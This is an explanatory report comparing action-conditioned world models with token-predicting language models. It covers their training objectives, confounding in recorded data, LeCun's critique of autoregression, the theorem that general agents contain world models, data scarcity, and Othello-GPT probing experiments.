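# Action-conditioned world models and token-predicting language models: what each predicts and where each falls short

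## States, actions and tokens: the two kinds of model

An action-conditioned world model is a machine-learning model that predicts how an environment will change after a particular action. For example, a robot's world model might take a camera image and a planned arm movement and predict the next image. A large language model (LLM) is a large neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Both kinds of model learn by predicting recorded data, and engineers often build both using the transformer, a network design that processes a sequence by weighing how much each item matters to the others. The two kinds differ in what they predict and what information they predict it from. Researchers disagree about how much that difference matters for machines that act in the physical world.

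### A cup near the edge of a table

Suppose a robot arm's gripper is touching an opaque cup with no handle on a table. The cup's base is 8 cm across and sits 2 cm from the table's edge. If the arm slowly pushes the cup 5 cm towards the edge, the cup overhangs but stays upright, because its centre is still above the table. If the arm pushes it 7 cm, the centre passes the edge and the cup falls.

The terms for describing scenes like this one come from control theory and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards). Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines them in a way that covers both robots and software agents. The *state* is everything about the environment at one moment that affects what happens next. Here that includes where the arm and the cup are, how fast they are moving, how full the cup is, and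 how slippery the table is. The *observation* is the information the robot receives about the state, in this case one camera image. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that video frames give only a partial and indirect view of the world. This image, for example, doesn't show the coffee inside the cup.

An *action* is what the robot does to the environment. For a robot arm, Zhu describes the typical action as seven numbers, six for the position and orientation of the hand and one for the gripper. A lower-level controller turns those numbers into motor commands, so a model that learns from such actions learns how the arm and its controller respond together rather than how the motors respond.

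The *history* is the sequence of observations and actions so far. It can contain information that a single image lacks. For example, if an earlier nudge made the cup rock instead of slide, that is evidence of a sticky tabletop, where even a 5 cm push might tip the cup over. A *policy* is a rule or network that chooses an action based on the history and the task. Given the task "put the cup on the shelf", a policy returns a movement, but it need not predict what will happen to the cup.

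### What a language model receives and returns

An LLM works on tokens, which are pieces of text from a finite vocabulary. A program first splits the text into these tokens, and their size is a design choice. The University of Delaware's *Vocabulary*, a glossary for a workshop on language models, contrasts a small Shakespeare model, whose 65 tokens are single characters, with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with about 50,000 tokens, most of them fragments of words.

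Given the text "A robot arm pushes a cup towards the edge of a table. The cup", the LLM returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary, perhaps a high one for "falls", a lower one for "slides" and a very low one for "sings". A program picks a token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. This is called autoregressive prediction, and a chatbot produces its whole answer this way.

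The sentence about the cup doesn't specify how far it is pushed, so the cup falling and the cup stopping at the edge are both reasonable continuations. If a fuller description included the measurements, the correct continuation would depend on geometry, and an LLM might well produce it, since it can write out the arithmetic before answering.

Developers train an LLM in stages. During *pretraining*, the network processes an enormous body of text. At each position, an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. According to the documentation of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, a model at this stage is not inherently good at answering questions or following instructions. Two more stages usually follow, according to Binghamton University's introductory course *How AI Actually Works*. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further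 on a smaller set of curated examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare and score the model's outputs, and training shifts the model towards outputs that people prefer.

Early pretraining can fairly be described as only predicting the next word of internet text, but that description doesn't fit a current LLM well. The finished model still produces one token at a time, but its probabilities no longer simply reflect what a writer would have put next. Its training data also includes more than text from the internet. Anthropic trained Claude Fable 5, a 2026 model, on public internet material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which software generates for training.

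### What an action-conditioned model receives and returns

An action-conditioned model receives the camera image, usually with some of the history, and a candidate movement. It should return an image of a cup going over the edge for a 7 cm push, and of the cup overhanging but staying up for a 5 cm push from the same starting image. A robot can compare the two predictions before it moves. In Live Science's *'World models' are the future of AI, but how do they work?*, the Columbia University computer scientist Yunzhu Li defines a world model by this ability, "action-conditioned future prediction".

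To learn it, a model needs recordings that pair each observation with the action the robot took and the observation that followed. Such recordings are much harder to get than text. Manling Li, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, told Live Science that people often have to painstakingly curate action-labelled video, and that most of each recording carries little information because an action may change only a small number of pixels.

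Partly for that reason, many models compress an observation or a history into a *latent representation*, a list of numbers, and predict the next list instead of pixels. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) gives the example of a driver, who has to anticipate the other cars but can ignore the individual leaves on the trees by the road. For the cup, a useful latent representation could drop the grain of the wood but would have to keep the 2 cm gap, and nothing guarantees that the network will keep it. Zhu warns against confusing a latent representation with the state, because the state belongs to the environment, while the network constructs the representation from what the robot has observed and may lose something important. A list of numbers is also much harder to debug than a predicted image, in which an engineer can see that the cup has vanished.

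A *passive predictor* does not take actions as input. The usual example is an ordinary video model, which receives the frames so far and predicts the next ones. Such a model can learn from the vast amount of video without action labels, and Zhu expects some of what it learns to carry over to action-conditioned models, which might then need fewer labelled recordings. But its predictions average over whatever people did in the training videos. Given a picture of a hand beside a cup, a model trained on kitchen footage will tend to predict that the hand picks up the cup, since that is what hands in kitchens usually do. A robot could not use this model to predict the effect of a 7 cm push, because the model has no input for specifying the push.

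### From Craik's small-scale model to neural networks

The idea is older than machine learning, and it included an organism's own actions from the start. Kenneth Craik, a British psychologist, proposed that thinking works by running a model of its subject. By a model he meant any physical system with the same "relation-structure" as the process it imitates. Kelvin's tide predictor, an arrangement of pulleys and levers, looks nothing like the sea, but it gives the right water level because it combines oscillations as the tide does. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) wrote that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality "and of its own possible actions" in its head could try out alternatives and react to situations before they arose.

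Engineers developed a similar idea. According to LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), models that predict the next state from the current state and a possible action have been standard since the 1950s in optimal control, the mathematics of steering physical systems. In 1990 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a neural-network controller with an extra "world model" module that learned to predict future inputs from earlier inputs and actions. *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), treats this as an early formulation of the modern concept. In *Planning with an Adaptive World Model* (1990), Thrun, Möller and Linden used the same term for a network that learned from interaction with an unknown environment. They used the network for planning in a robotics application and a pole-balancing task.

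Researchers usually date the current wave of work from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which describes an agent for a car-racing video game made of three parts. One network compressed each frame of the game into 32 numbers. A second network, which had a memory, took those numbers and the driver's action and predicted a probability distribution over the next 32 numbers. A small controller with 867 adjustable parameters steered, accelerated and braked. The two large networks learned from 10,000 runs of random driving, without access to the score. With only the compressed frame as input, the controller averaged 632 points and wobbled round the corners. With the second network's memory as an additional input, it averaged 906, above the 900 that counts as solving the game. The memory helped because the second network had picked up information useful for driving while learning to predict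 the next frame. The agent did not plan by comparing imagined futures before it acted.

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a design for autonomous agents centred on a world model. The model estimates what the agent's senses have missed about the present and predicts the states that would follow from imagined actions, preferably in a latent space. He has since raised more than $1 billion for AMI Labs, a company that intends to build such models.

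### What people mean by "world model"

The meaning of "world model" broadened as the idea spread. In model-based reinforcement learning the term has a narrow meaning, which Zidan and colleagues define as a learned function that predicts the next state from the current state and action, together with a second function that predicts the reward. *From Masks to Worlds* (2025) lists three sorts of system now called "world simulators": generators of explicit 3D scenes, passive video generators, and interactive environments that a user or an agent can move around in, such as Google DeepMind's Genie series. In robotics, according to *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), some authors even apply "world model" to predictive structure that may be implicit inside a large policy.

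Whether video generators count as world models is disputed. OpenAI described its video model Sora as a "world simulator". Yunzhu Li objects that Sora cannot show what would have happened under a different action, because it learned from video without action labels and conditions the whole clip on one initial prompt. A prompt does seem to be a sort of action, since "the arm knocks the cup off the table" and "the arm lifts the cup" will produce different videos. But the prompt comes only once, at the start, and training on unlabelled video does little to tie the words "7 cm" to a displacement of 7 cm. A model can, however, learn to condition on actions without action labels. Genie, as Zhu explains, infers its own action codes from unlabelled video and conditions its predictions on them, although somebody still has to connect those codes to commands that a real machine can execute.

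The term has a different meaning in research on the internal workings of neural networks, including LLMs, where a world model is an internal representation. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, try to make this precise. Roughly, a network contains a world model if a simple function, typically linear, can recover a simplified description of the world from the network's internal activity. They add conditions to exclude trivial cases. For example, the network hasn't learned the description if an equally simple function could recover it from the raw input. Their main illustration is a network that other researchers had trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased.

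This definition deliberately leaves out both actions and performance. Li and colleagues observe that a lookup table could predict every position in tic-tac-toe perfectly, but that calling the table a model of the game would be unhelpful. A system can therefore be a world model in either sense without being one in the other. An LLM might hold an accurate internal record of where the cup stands and still predict the result of a push badly. Ha and Schmidhuber's networks predict the results of actions but need not contain an internal representation of the world.

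From here on, "world model" without qualification means a learned model that predicts the next observation or state, or a latent representation of it, from the history and a chosen action. *World Model for Robot Learning* uses much the same definition. Others are broader. Zhu counts passive predictors as world models, and LeCun's module may also predict how the world develops when nobody intervenes. The narrower definition is useful because it picks out the models that a robot could use to choose between a 5 cm push and a 7 cm one.

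### Same network, different prediction

For the scene with the cup, the inputs and outputs look like this:

| Model | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| LLM | "A robot arm pushes a cup towards the edge of a table. The cup" | Probabilities for the next token, such as "falls" |
| Passive predictor | The images so far | The next image, as such scenes usually continue |
| Action-conditioned world model | The images and movements so far, and a 7 cm push | The next image, or its latent representation, after that push |
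| Policy | The images and movements so far, and the task "put the cup on the shelf" | The next movement |

A transformer can do any of these jobs. Zhu describes designs in which a single transformer feeds separate output layers, one for future images and one for actions. Knowing that a system is a transformer, or that it predicts tokens, is therefore little help in deciding which row of the table it belongs in. Transformers also aren't the only option. Ha and Schmidhuber used an older recurrent design for their predictor, and Manling Li thinks that transformers suit dense language data better than video in which little changes.

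Tokens can represent things other than words. RT-2, a robot-control model, starts from a network pretrained on images and text and learns to output tokens that encode arm movements. It is both a next-token predictor and a policy, but it does not output predictions of how those movements will affect objects around the robot. Other groups have trained LLMs further on records of interaction, for instance with websites, so that the model predicts what a page will show after a click. Such a model is both an LLM and a world model. A single network can also learn a policy and a world model in the same training run. If a robot's log alternates images with movements, all encoded as tokens, a network trained to predict each token from the ones before it learns a policy from the movement tokens and learns the effects of those movements from the image tokens that follow.

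## What the two training objectives ask for

Developers train both language models and world models by adjusting the network to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures how badly it predicts recorded data. Two networks with the same kind of loss can still learn quite different things, because one may receive the action as an input while the other does not, and because the records may come from people who acted for reasons that the records leave out.

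### The next token

For a text made of the tokens x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, the loss is

Loss = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, given the tokens before it, and Σ adds up the terms for all positions. This loss is called *cross-entropy*. Suppose the text continues with "falls". If the model gave "falls" a probability of 50%, that position adds 0.69 to the loss (using natural logarithms). If the model gave it 1%, the position adds 4.6.

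The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If "falls" follows a certain passage in 22% of cases, the best prediction gives it a probability of 22%. What people write about cups depends on how cups behave, so a network can lower its loss by picking up facts about cups. But the loss compares predictions only with text. In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) accept that LLMs represent some physical regularities internally, but argue that nothing in the objective forces this knowledge to be causally consistent or to update properly when something in the scene changes.

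### The next observation, with and without the action

An action-conditioned world model has a very similar loss. In the general form that Zhu gives, oₜ₊₁ is the next observation, hₜ is the history up to now, and aₜ is the action:

Loss = −Σ log p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ)

A passive predictor that learns from ordinary video has only the earlier observations to go on:

Loss = −Σ log p(oₜ₊₁ | o₀, …, oₜ)

Computing a probability for every possible image is hard, so some models output a single image instead and are trained to minimise its squared difference from the real one. The image with the smallest average squared error is the average of the possible outcomes, so if a cup might fall or stay up, the model returns a blur of both. Models that predict a distribution avoid this.

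Suppose a collection of videos shows a hand touching a cup near the edge of a table. In 20% of them the hand pushes the cup, and the cup falls 90% of the time. In the other 80% the hand pulls the cup back, and the cup falls 5% of the time. A passive predictor that has learned these data perfectly predicts a fall with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 22%. An action-conditioned model, which is told the action, predicts 90% for a push and 5% for a pull.

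Cups fall in 22% of videos like these, and more videos of the same kind would only confirm that figure. A robot that is about to push the cup needs the 90% figure, the chance that the cup falls when pushed. Knowing the action lowers the minimum average loss for predicting whether the cup falls from 0.53 to 0.22. In real footage the reduction is often smaller, because the hand's posture or movement partly reveals the coming action.

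### One table, four predictions

The same videos can train a policy, or a model that works backwards from the result to the action. All of these predictions come from one joint distribution over actions and outcomes:

| | Cup falls | Cup stays up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand pushes | 18% | 2% | 20% |
| Hand pulls back | 4% | 76% | 80% |
| Total | 22% | 78% | 100% |

The totals on the right are the policy of the people in the videos, who push 20% of the time. The totals at the bottom are the passive prediction. Dividing 18 by 20 gives the *forward dynamics*, the 90% chance that a pushed cup falls. Dividing 18 by 22 gives the *inverse dynamics*: if a cup fell, the chance that somebody pushed it is 82%. Zhu writes the general relation, with g for the task, as

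p(aₜ, oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, g) = π(aₜ | hₜ, g) × p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ, g)

p(aₜ, oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, g) = p(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, g) × p(aₜ | hₜ, oₜ₊₁, g)

The first line multiplies the policy π by the forward dynamics, and the second multiplies the passive prediction by the inverse dynamics. Behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy recorded actions, minimises −Σ log π(aₜ | hₜ, g). This loss again has the same form as the language model's.

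Inverse dynamics offers a way to control a robot with a passive video model. The video model predicts a desirable future, and the inverse model infers which action would lead to it. Zhu warns that the robot may be unable to bring about some predicted futures, and that several actions may produce similar outcomes. The inverse model also depends on how often each action appears in the recordings. If only 2% of the hands pushed, pushes would account for just 27% of the falls, but the forward prediction that a push topples the cup 90% of the time would stay the same.

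A network that predicts tokens can learn any of these conditionals. It learns a policy and forward dynamics from a robot's log that alternates observations with actions. Zhu points out that with the same training it learns passive prediction and inverse dynamics if engineers put each next observation before the action that led to it.

In *iVideoGPT*, Wu, Yin and colleagues trained a transformer to predict video one token at a time, with the usual cross-entropy loss. They turned each of a video's opening frames into 256 tokens and each later frame into only 16, since most of a scene stays the same, and marked each boundary between frames with a special token. They first trained the model on 1.4 million recordings of robots and people handling objects, without giving it the actions. For later training on particular robots, they added the action to the special token before each new frame, so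 that every prediction of that frame's tokens took it into account.

Adding actions turned the passive predictor into an action-conditioned world model without changing the loss on the video tokens. On a standard set of videos of a robot pushing objects, the model had to predict 15 frames from a single one. Its score for how much the generated videos differed from real ones, where lower is better, was 75.0 without actions and 60.8 with them. So next-token prediction is compatible with action-conditioning.

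### Predicting a latent representation

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the design that LeCun favours, predicts a latent representation of the next observation instead of the observation itself. On his slides for a talk at New York University, LeCun (2025) describes two parts: an encoder, which turns observations into representations, and a predictor, which takes the current representation and an action. With zₜ for the current representation and f for the predictor, a simple version of the loss is

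Loss = Σ ‖f(zₜ, aₜ) − zₜ₊₁‖²

which is the squared distance between the predicted representation and the one that the encoder produces from the real next observation.

An encoder can reduce this loss to zero by turning every observation into the same list of numbers, which the predictor then returns every time. The representation then contains no information. Researchers call this *collapse*. It cannot happen when the target is a real image or token, because the network cannot change those targets.

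To guard against collapse, engineers can train the encoder first and then freeze it, so that it cannot change to suit the predictor. They can require the network to reconstruct the image from the representation, as in the Dreamer agents, or to predict rewards. They can also add a loss term that penalises representations with too little variety. LeWorldModel, one of the systems Zhu describes, pushes the representations of different observations towards a Gaussian distribution that spreads equally in every direction, which a constant representation cannot match. *VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) replaces the single predicted representation with a probability distribution over representations, and proves that this version of the objective avoids collapse under certain conditions.

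Avoiding collapse does not make the representation useful. The grain of the wooden table never changes, so it is easy to predict, and an encoder could use much of its capacity to represent it and still get a low loss. A low prediction loss also doesn't guarantee that the representation is what Zhu calls *control sufficient*, meaning that an agent that sees only the representation can do as well as one that sees the entire history.

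Reconstructing images has the opposite weakness, because the model must use some of its capacity to reproduce noise. Huang tested this in a small artificial system with a distracting, highly variable signal, like a television showing static. His latent models filtered out the distraction, while the models that reconstructed observations did not. The result illustrates the argument for latent prediction, but a toy system is weak evidence about real video, such as footage from a kitchen.

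### When the records mislead

An action-conditioned model can predict the recorded data perfectly and still be wrong about what its robot's actions will do. Suppose human operators push 1,000 cups, half heavy and half light. The operators can feel the weight, but the records don't include it. They push hard on 90% of the heavy cups and 10% of the light ones. A hard push topples 10% of heavy cups and 80% of light ones.

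The records then contain 500 hard pushes, 450 on heavy cups and 50 on light ones. 45 of the heavy cups and 40 of the light ones fall, so a model that learns from the records predicts that a hard push has a 17% chance of toppling a cup. But a robot that pushes hard on every cup will topple 50 of the 500 heavy cups and 400 of the 500 light ones, or 45% of them all. The recorded hard pushes toppled a smaller share because the operators had mostly used them on heavy cups.

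Statisticians call the weight a *confounder*, because it influenced both the action and the outcome. In the notation of causal inference, the model learned P(fall | hard push), while the robot needs P(fall | do(hard push)), where "do" means that somebody sets the action without regard to the hidden weight:

P(fall | hard push) = Σ P(fall | hard push, weight) × P(weight | hard push)

P(fall | do(hard push)) = Σ P(fall | hard push, weight) × P(weight)

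Both formulas sum over the two weights and differ only in the share of heavy cups they use. The first uses the share among the cups that operators pushed hard (90%), and the second uses the share among all cups (50%).

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses the same distinction to explain a problem with sequence models that act. In its example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that learns from the expert's records, but never sees what the expert was told, correctly learns that the opened box always contains the prize in those records. If the model then chooses a box at random and treats its own choice like one of the expert's, it predicts the prize with certainty, although the right probability is one half.

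Ortega and colleagues use the term *self-delusion* for a model mistaking its own actions for evidence about the world, and they treat it as separate from the confounding of recorded data. Both problems can affect the robot. Suppose it pushes a cup hard and the cup stays up. If the robot's model treats the push as an operator's, it assigns a 98% probability to the cup being heavy. If it treats the push as its own choice and learns only from the result, the probability is 82%. An LLM can make a similar mistake when it writes a guess and then continues as though the guess were established. In an imagined conversation at the start of their report, a fast-food chatbot keeps returning to its own claim that cheeseburgers are on the menu, however often the customer says it's tacos.

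The difference between conditioning and intervening disappears when the model observes everything that influenced the action. A force sensor that measured the weight would be enough, and a history that includes an earlier nudge might be too. The difference also disappears when whoever collects the data picks actions at random, as Ha and Schmidhuber did for their car-racing agent. However, a robot that moves at random seldom does anything useful.

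Alaswad and colleagues make a common argument for world models, that LLMs learn from passive text and so capture only correlations, whereas a transition function with an action input matches the "do" notation by construction. They add that a world model trained on passive data may still learn spurious correlations, and the heavy cups show how large the error can be. An action input lets an engineer ask what a hard push would do, but whether the answer is right depends on how people collected the data. The claim about LLMs also needs qualifying, because text includes reports of experiments in which people intervened, and reinforcement learning trains a model on the results of its own actions.

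### LeCun's case against next-token prediction

LeCun is the best-known critic of next-token prediction as a route to intelligent machines. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports the argument from his 2025 talk. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

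P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per token, a 100-token answer has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of being correct. At 1,000 tokens, the chance is about 0.004%. LeCun also writes on his slide that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)."

The arithmetic is right, so the dispute is about the assumptions. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error can be corrected later. None of them fits an LLM well. Most tokens in an answer follow almost automatically from the ones before. If only 5 of the 100 tokens can be wrong, each with a 1% error rate, the answer is correct about 95% of the time. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) finds that generating token by token does reduce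 reliability, but at a rate that depends on how strongly the output tokens are correlated.

Correction makes an even bigger difference. Miranda's alternative is a process with two states, on track and off track, and some chance of recovery at each step. If the chance of going wrong is 1% per step and the chance of recovering is 10%, the process spends about 91% of its time on track (0.10 ÷ 0.11), however long it runs. An LLM can recover by noticing and correcting a mistake, or by trying again after a program such as a proof checker rejects a bad step. Miranda proposes to test which of the two formulas fits real systems but reports no results, so the recovery rate here is only an illustration.

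It is also unclear what should count as an error. There are many good ways to describe a falling cup, and a token that a human writer would rarely choose doesn't necessarily make the description false. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* similarly argues that text can move away from the training distribution without becoming incoherent or untrue.

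According to *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026), a Stanford blog post, LeCun objects to autoregressive models because they commit to one token at a time. He recommends energy-based models instead, which give a single score to a complete answer. But turning these scores into probabilities requires a sum over every possible answer, which takes an enormous amount of computation. Next-token prediction replaces this sum with a small one over the vocabulary at each step.

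World models have the same problem with long chains. In a rollout, each prediction becomes the model's next input, so a mistake at one step affects all the later ones. Suppose each step adds an error of 1 mm to the cup's predicted position. If earlier errors neither grow nor shrink, the prediction is off by 20 mm after 20 steps. If each step also magnifies the existing error by 10%, as might happen when the cup is tipping over, the prediction is off by 57 mm. If each step instead shrinks the existing error by 10%, as might happen when the cup is sliding into a corner, it is off by 9 mm.

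Alaswad and colleagues argue that world models are better placed because they can correct themselves with feedback from the environment. Robots do this in model-predictive control, where they carry out only the first planned action, observe the result, and plan again. But an LLM agent does much the same when it runs a program, reads the error message and revises the program. The important difference is whether a system checks its predictions along the way or predicts far ahead without new observations, and either kind of model can be used in either way. Feedback is less helpful in physical tasks when a mistake can't be undone, such as breaking a cup, whereas an agent can delete a bad line of code.

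The exponential formula is the weakest part of LeCun's case, but his other arguments do not depend on it. He argues that next-token prediction suits text because a vocabulary is finite, whereas nobody can list all the images that might come next. According to a Chinese news report by IT之家, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said in Seoul in October that predicting the next word works very well for programming and mathematics, but that most information in the real world is far less predictable than language. He also pointed out that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, while no car can yet drive itself everywhere.

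In a debate with LeCun reported by The Decoder, Adam Brown of Google DeepMind replied that a simple objective can produce complex abilities. Evolution produced them by selecting for little more than the number of offspring, and LLMs solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data. This is a good argument against the view that predicting tokens can only produce superficial imitation, but it does not explain how a model could learn to control a robot arm from data with almost no recordings of arm movements. Converting video into tokens, as Wu and colleagues did, avoids having to list all possible images but loses some detail.

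### Is a language model already a world model?

In *From Tokens to States*, Dubois (2026) argues that LLMs are a special case of world models. He defines a world model by a set of states, a set of actions, a starting distribution and a transition function that gives the next state. In an LLM, the state is the text so far, the action is the choice of the next token, and the transition adds that token to the text.

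The claim is correct under his definition, but it shows very little. Let the state be "The robot pushes the cup 7 cm. The cup" and let the action be "falls". The transition function returns "The robot pushes the cup 7 cm. The cup falls". If the action is "sings", the function appends "sings" instead. It is always right, needs no training, and contains no information about cups. Dubois acknowledges that the transition is trivial and that everything the LLM has learned is in the policy that chooses the tokens, so in this report's terms he has shown that an LLM is a policy for writing.

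A more useful way to connect the two is to treat a description of a scene as the state and a described movement as the action, and have the LLM write a description of what happens next. The LLM's learned probabilities then make up the transition function. In this sense, an LLM is an action-conditioned world model to the extent that its predictions are accurate, which experiments can test.

Dubois's second argument does not depend on the definition. He says the tokens are only the model's interface, and its knowledge of the world is in its internal activity. He cites networks that learned to represent the board in the game Othello after training only on lists of moves. He also describes designs between an LLM and a JEPA, which predict several tokens at once, a summary of the text to come, or their own next internal representation. All of these can still learn from ordinary text. According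 to Dubois, the sharp break comes only when the model has to predict the result of an external action, because text no longer supplies the training data. He agrees with LeCun that planning with such a model is beyond current LLMs, but they disagree about whether achieving it requires starting over.

### What a capable agent must have learned

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can achieve many different goals, its policy must contain an accurate model of its environment, however its developers trained it.

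The environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions, and fixed rules. The agent can see the full state, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent receives a goal, which may be a long sequence of sub-goals, and chooses its actions without randomness. For every goal of up to n sub-goals, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best that any agent could achieve. Then somebody who can only give the agent goals and watch its choices can work out the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error of the estimate is at most

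√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, the agent chooses between bets. Suppose a push topples the cup 90% of the time, and the cup can always be put back. An experimenter asks the agent to push the cup ten times and achieve one of two results: the cup falls at most k times, or it falls more than k times. The agent's first action shows which result it is going for. With k = 8, the better choice is "more than 8", which has a 74% chance. With k = 9, the better choice is "at most 9", which has a 65% chance. The agent's choice switches at 9 out of 10, which reveals the 90%. An agent could not choose well for every k unless its policy somehow reflected how often the cup falls.

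For this push, if an agent does at least 90% as well as the best possible one (δ = 0.1), the formula gives an error of at most 14 percentage points for goals with 11 sub-goals and 4.5 points for goals with 101. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model of the environment. Richens and colleagues prove that for agents whose goals concern only the next state, the policy need not contain any information about the probabilities.

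The method was also tested on a small random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The method still recovered the environment's rules with a low average error, and the error was lower for agents that could handle longer goals.

Richens and colleagues think the theorem strengthens the case for building explicit world models, because an agent that has to learn a model anyway might as well learn it directly. But the theorem doesn't show that engineers should build them, and it covers any sufficiently capable agent, including one that consists of an LLM. It proves that the agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but not whether the agent uses that information to plan. It also doesn't establish whether any existing LLM or robot meets its conditions.

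The theorem's conditions also don't hold in a kitchen, where a broken cup can't return to its earlier state and a camera doesn't show everything. The agent may also have learned nothing about rare dangers. If a push breaks the table once in 1,000 times, the error bound for the agent with 101 sub-goals is almost five times that probability. Finally, the theorem covers only new goals in a familiar environment. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more causal knowledge.

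*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the conditions by allowing agents that act at random and agents that see only part of the state, provided that δ is below one half. Cifuentes acknowledges that the second extension is odd. Because the goals have no time limit, the best strategy in the proof is to act at random until the right situations come up. The goals also refer to the true state, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. The result would no longer hold in general if the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, and Cifuentes suspects that a penalty for slowness might break it too.

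### How much data each objective can use

Next-token prediction can train on any text, without sensors or labels. Dubois estimates that the internet has about 10¹³ tokens of text, which would take a person more than 500 million hours to read at five tokens a second. He estimates that there are about 10⁹ samples of recordings that include an action and its result, or about 28,000 hours at ten samples a second. Wu and colleagues used 1.4 million recordings, which would total about 3,900 hours if each lasted ten seconds. Some of those recordings show people and have no robot actions.

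The two figures are in different units, since one sample can include a whole image. Wu and colleagues use 256 tokens for a full frame. At that rate, a billion images come to about 2.6 × 10¹¹ tokens, which would make text about 40 times as plentiful instead of 10,000 times. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so most of those tokens add little. Robot data are also harder to pool than text because robots differ in their bodies and commands, and the seven numbers that command one robot may be meaningless for another.

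By contrast, LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, compared with about 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes in the text used to train an LLM. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he was still making this argument at a conference in Paris in July. The numbers show that the physical world readily supplies a great deal of data, but not that the data is the right kind for an action-conditioned model. A child knows which movements it made, while most video comes without that information. Bytes are also a poor measure of what there is to learn, because a second of video of a motionless cup takes up far more of them than the sentence "The cup did not move."

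Engineers therefore try to make the most of video without action labels. They can pretrain a model on it. They can also use a method Zhu describes, training an inverse dynamics model on the labelled recordings and then using it to fill in the missing actions in the unlabelled video. He also notes that predicting images makes better use of each recording than copying actions does. One step of a robot's log contains perhaps seven numbers describing the action, but hundreds of thousands of pixels showing what happened next.

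## Experiments in small worlds whose rules are known

A network can reach a low loss by learning the rules of its environment or by learning many shortcuts. To find out which it has learned, researchers pick a small world whose rules they know completely, such as a board game or a street map. They train a transformer from scratch on sequences recorded from that world, then test whether the network has recovered the rules.

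The main experiments use small networks that are not LLMs, since their training data contain no text and their vocabularies consist of things like board squares and compass directions. The largest, which learned taxi routes, has 1.5 billion parameters, about the size of GPT-2. The networks are not action-conditioned world models either. A network trained on game records receives the moves so far and predicts the next move, and the board never appears in the data. But the board determines which moves are legal, so tracking it would lower the loss. The experiments test whether next-token training produces an internal record of the state, which interpretability researchers call a world model, and whether the network uses that record.

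### Probes and interventions

A transformer processes a sequence in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every position in the sequence. A *probe* is a much simpler model that predicts a fact about the world from these activations, such as whether a certain square is empty. Researchers know the true answers, so they can train the probe on some games and test it on others. A linear probe only computes weighted sums of the activations, while a nonlinear probe is a small neural network. As a control, researchers train the same kind of probe on the activations of an untrained network, because even random weights preserve some information about the input.

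A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the network might not use it. To check, researchers use a *causal intervention*, in which they change the activations partway through the calculation so that the probe reads a different state, then look at the network's prediction. If they change a white disc to a black one in this way and the network predicts the moves that would be legal with a black disc, it was using that information.

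### Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, but a list of moves doesn't include these changes.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from Othello games. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. They did not give it the rules or tell it which squares are next to each other. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Another learned from about 112,000 championship games, and its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time. The rate for an untrained network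 was 93%.

The network could not have done this by memorising games. In one test, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still only 0.02%.

A nonlinear probe could read the board from the network's activations. At the best layer, it was wrong about 1.7% of the squares, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. The researchers also changed the network's recorded state of one square in each of 1,000 positions, then compared its predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. After this intervention, an average of 0.12 moves were wrong or missing, compared with 2.68 without it. The intervention worked equally well for boards that no legal game can produce, so the network was not just recalling familiar positions.

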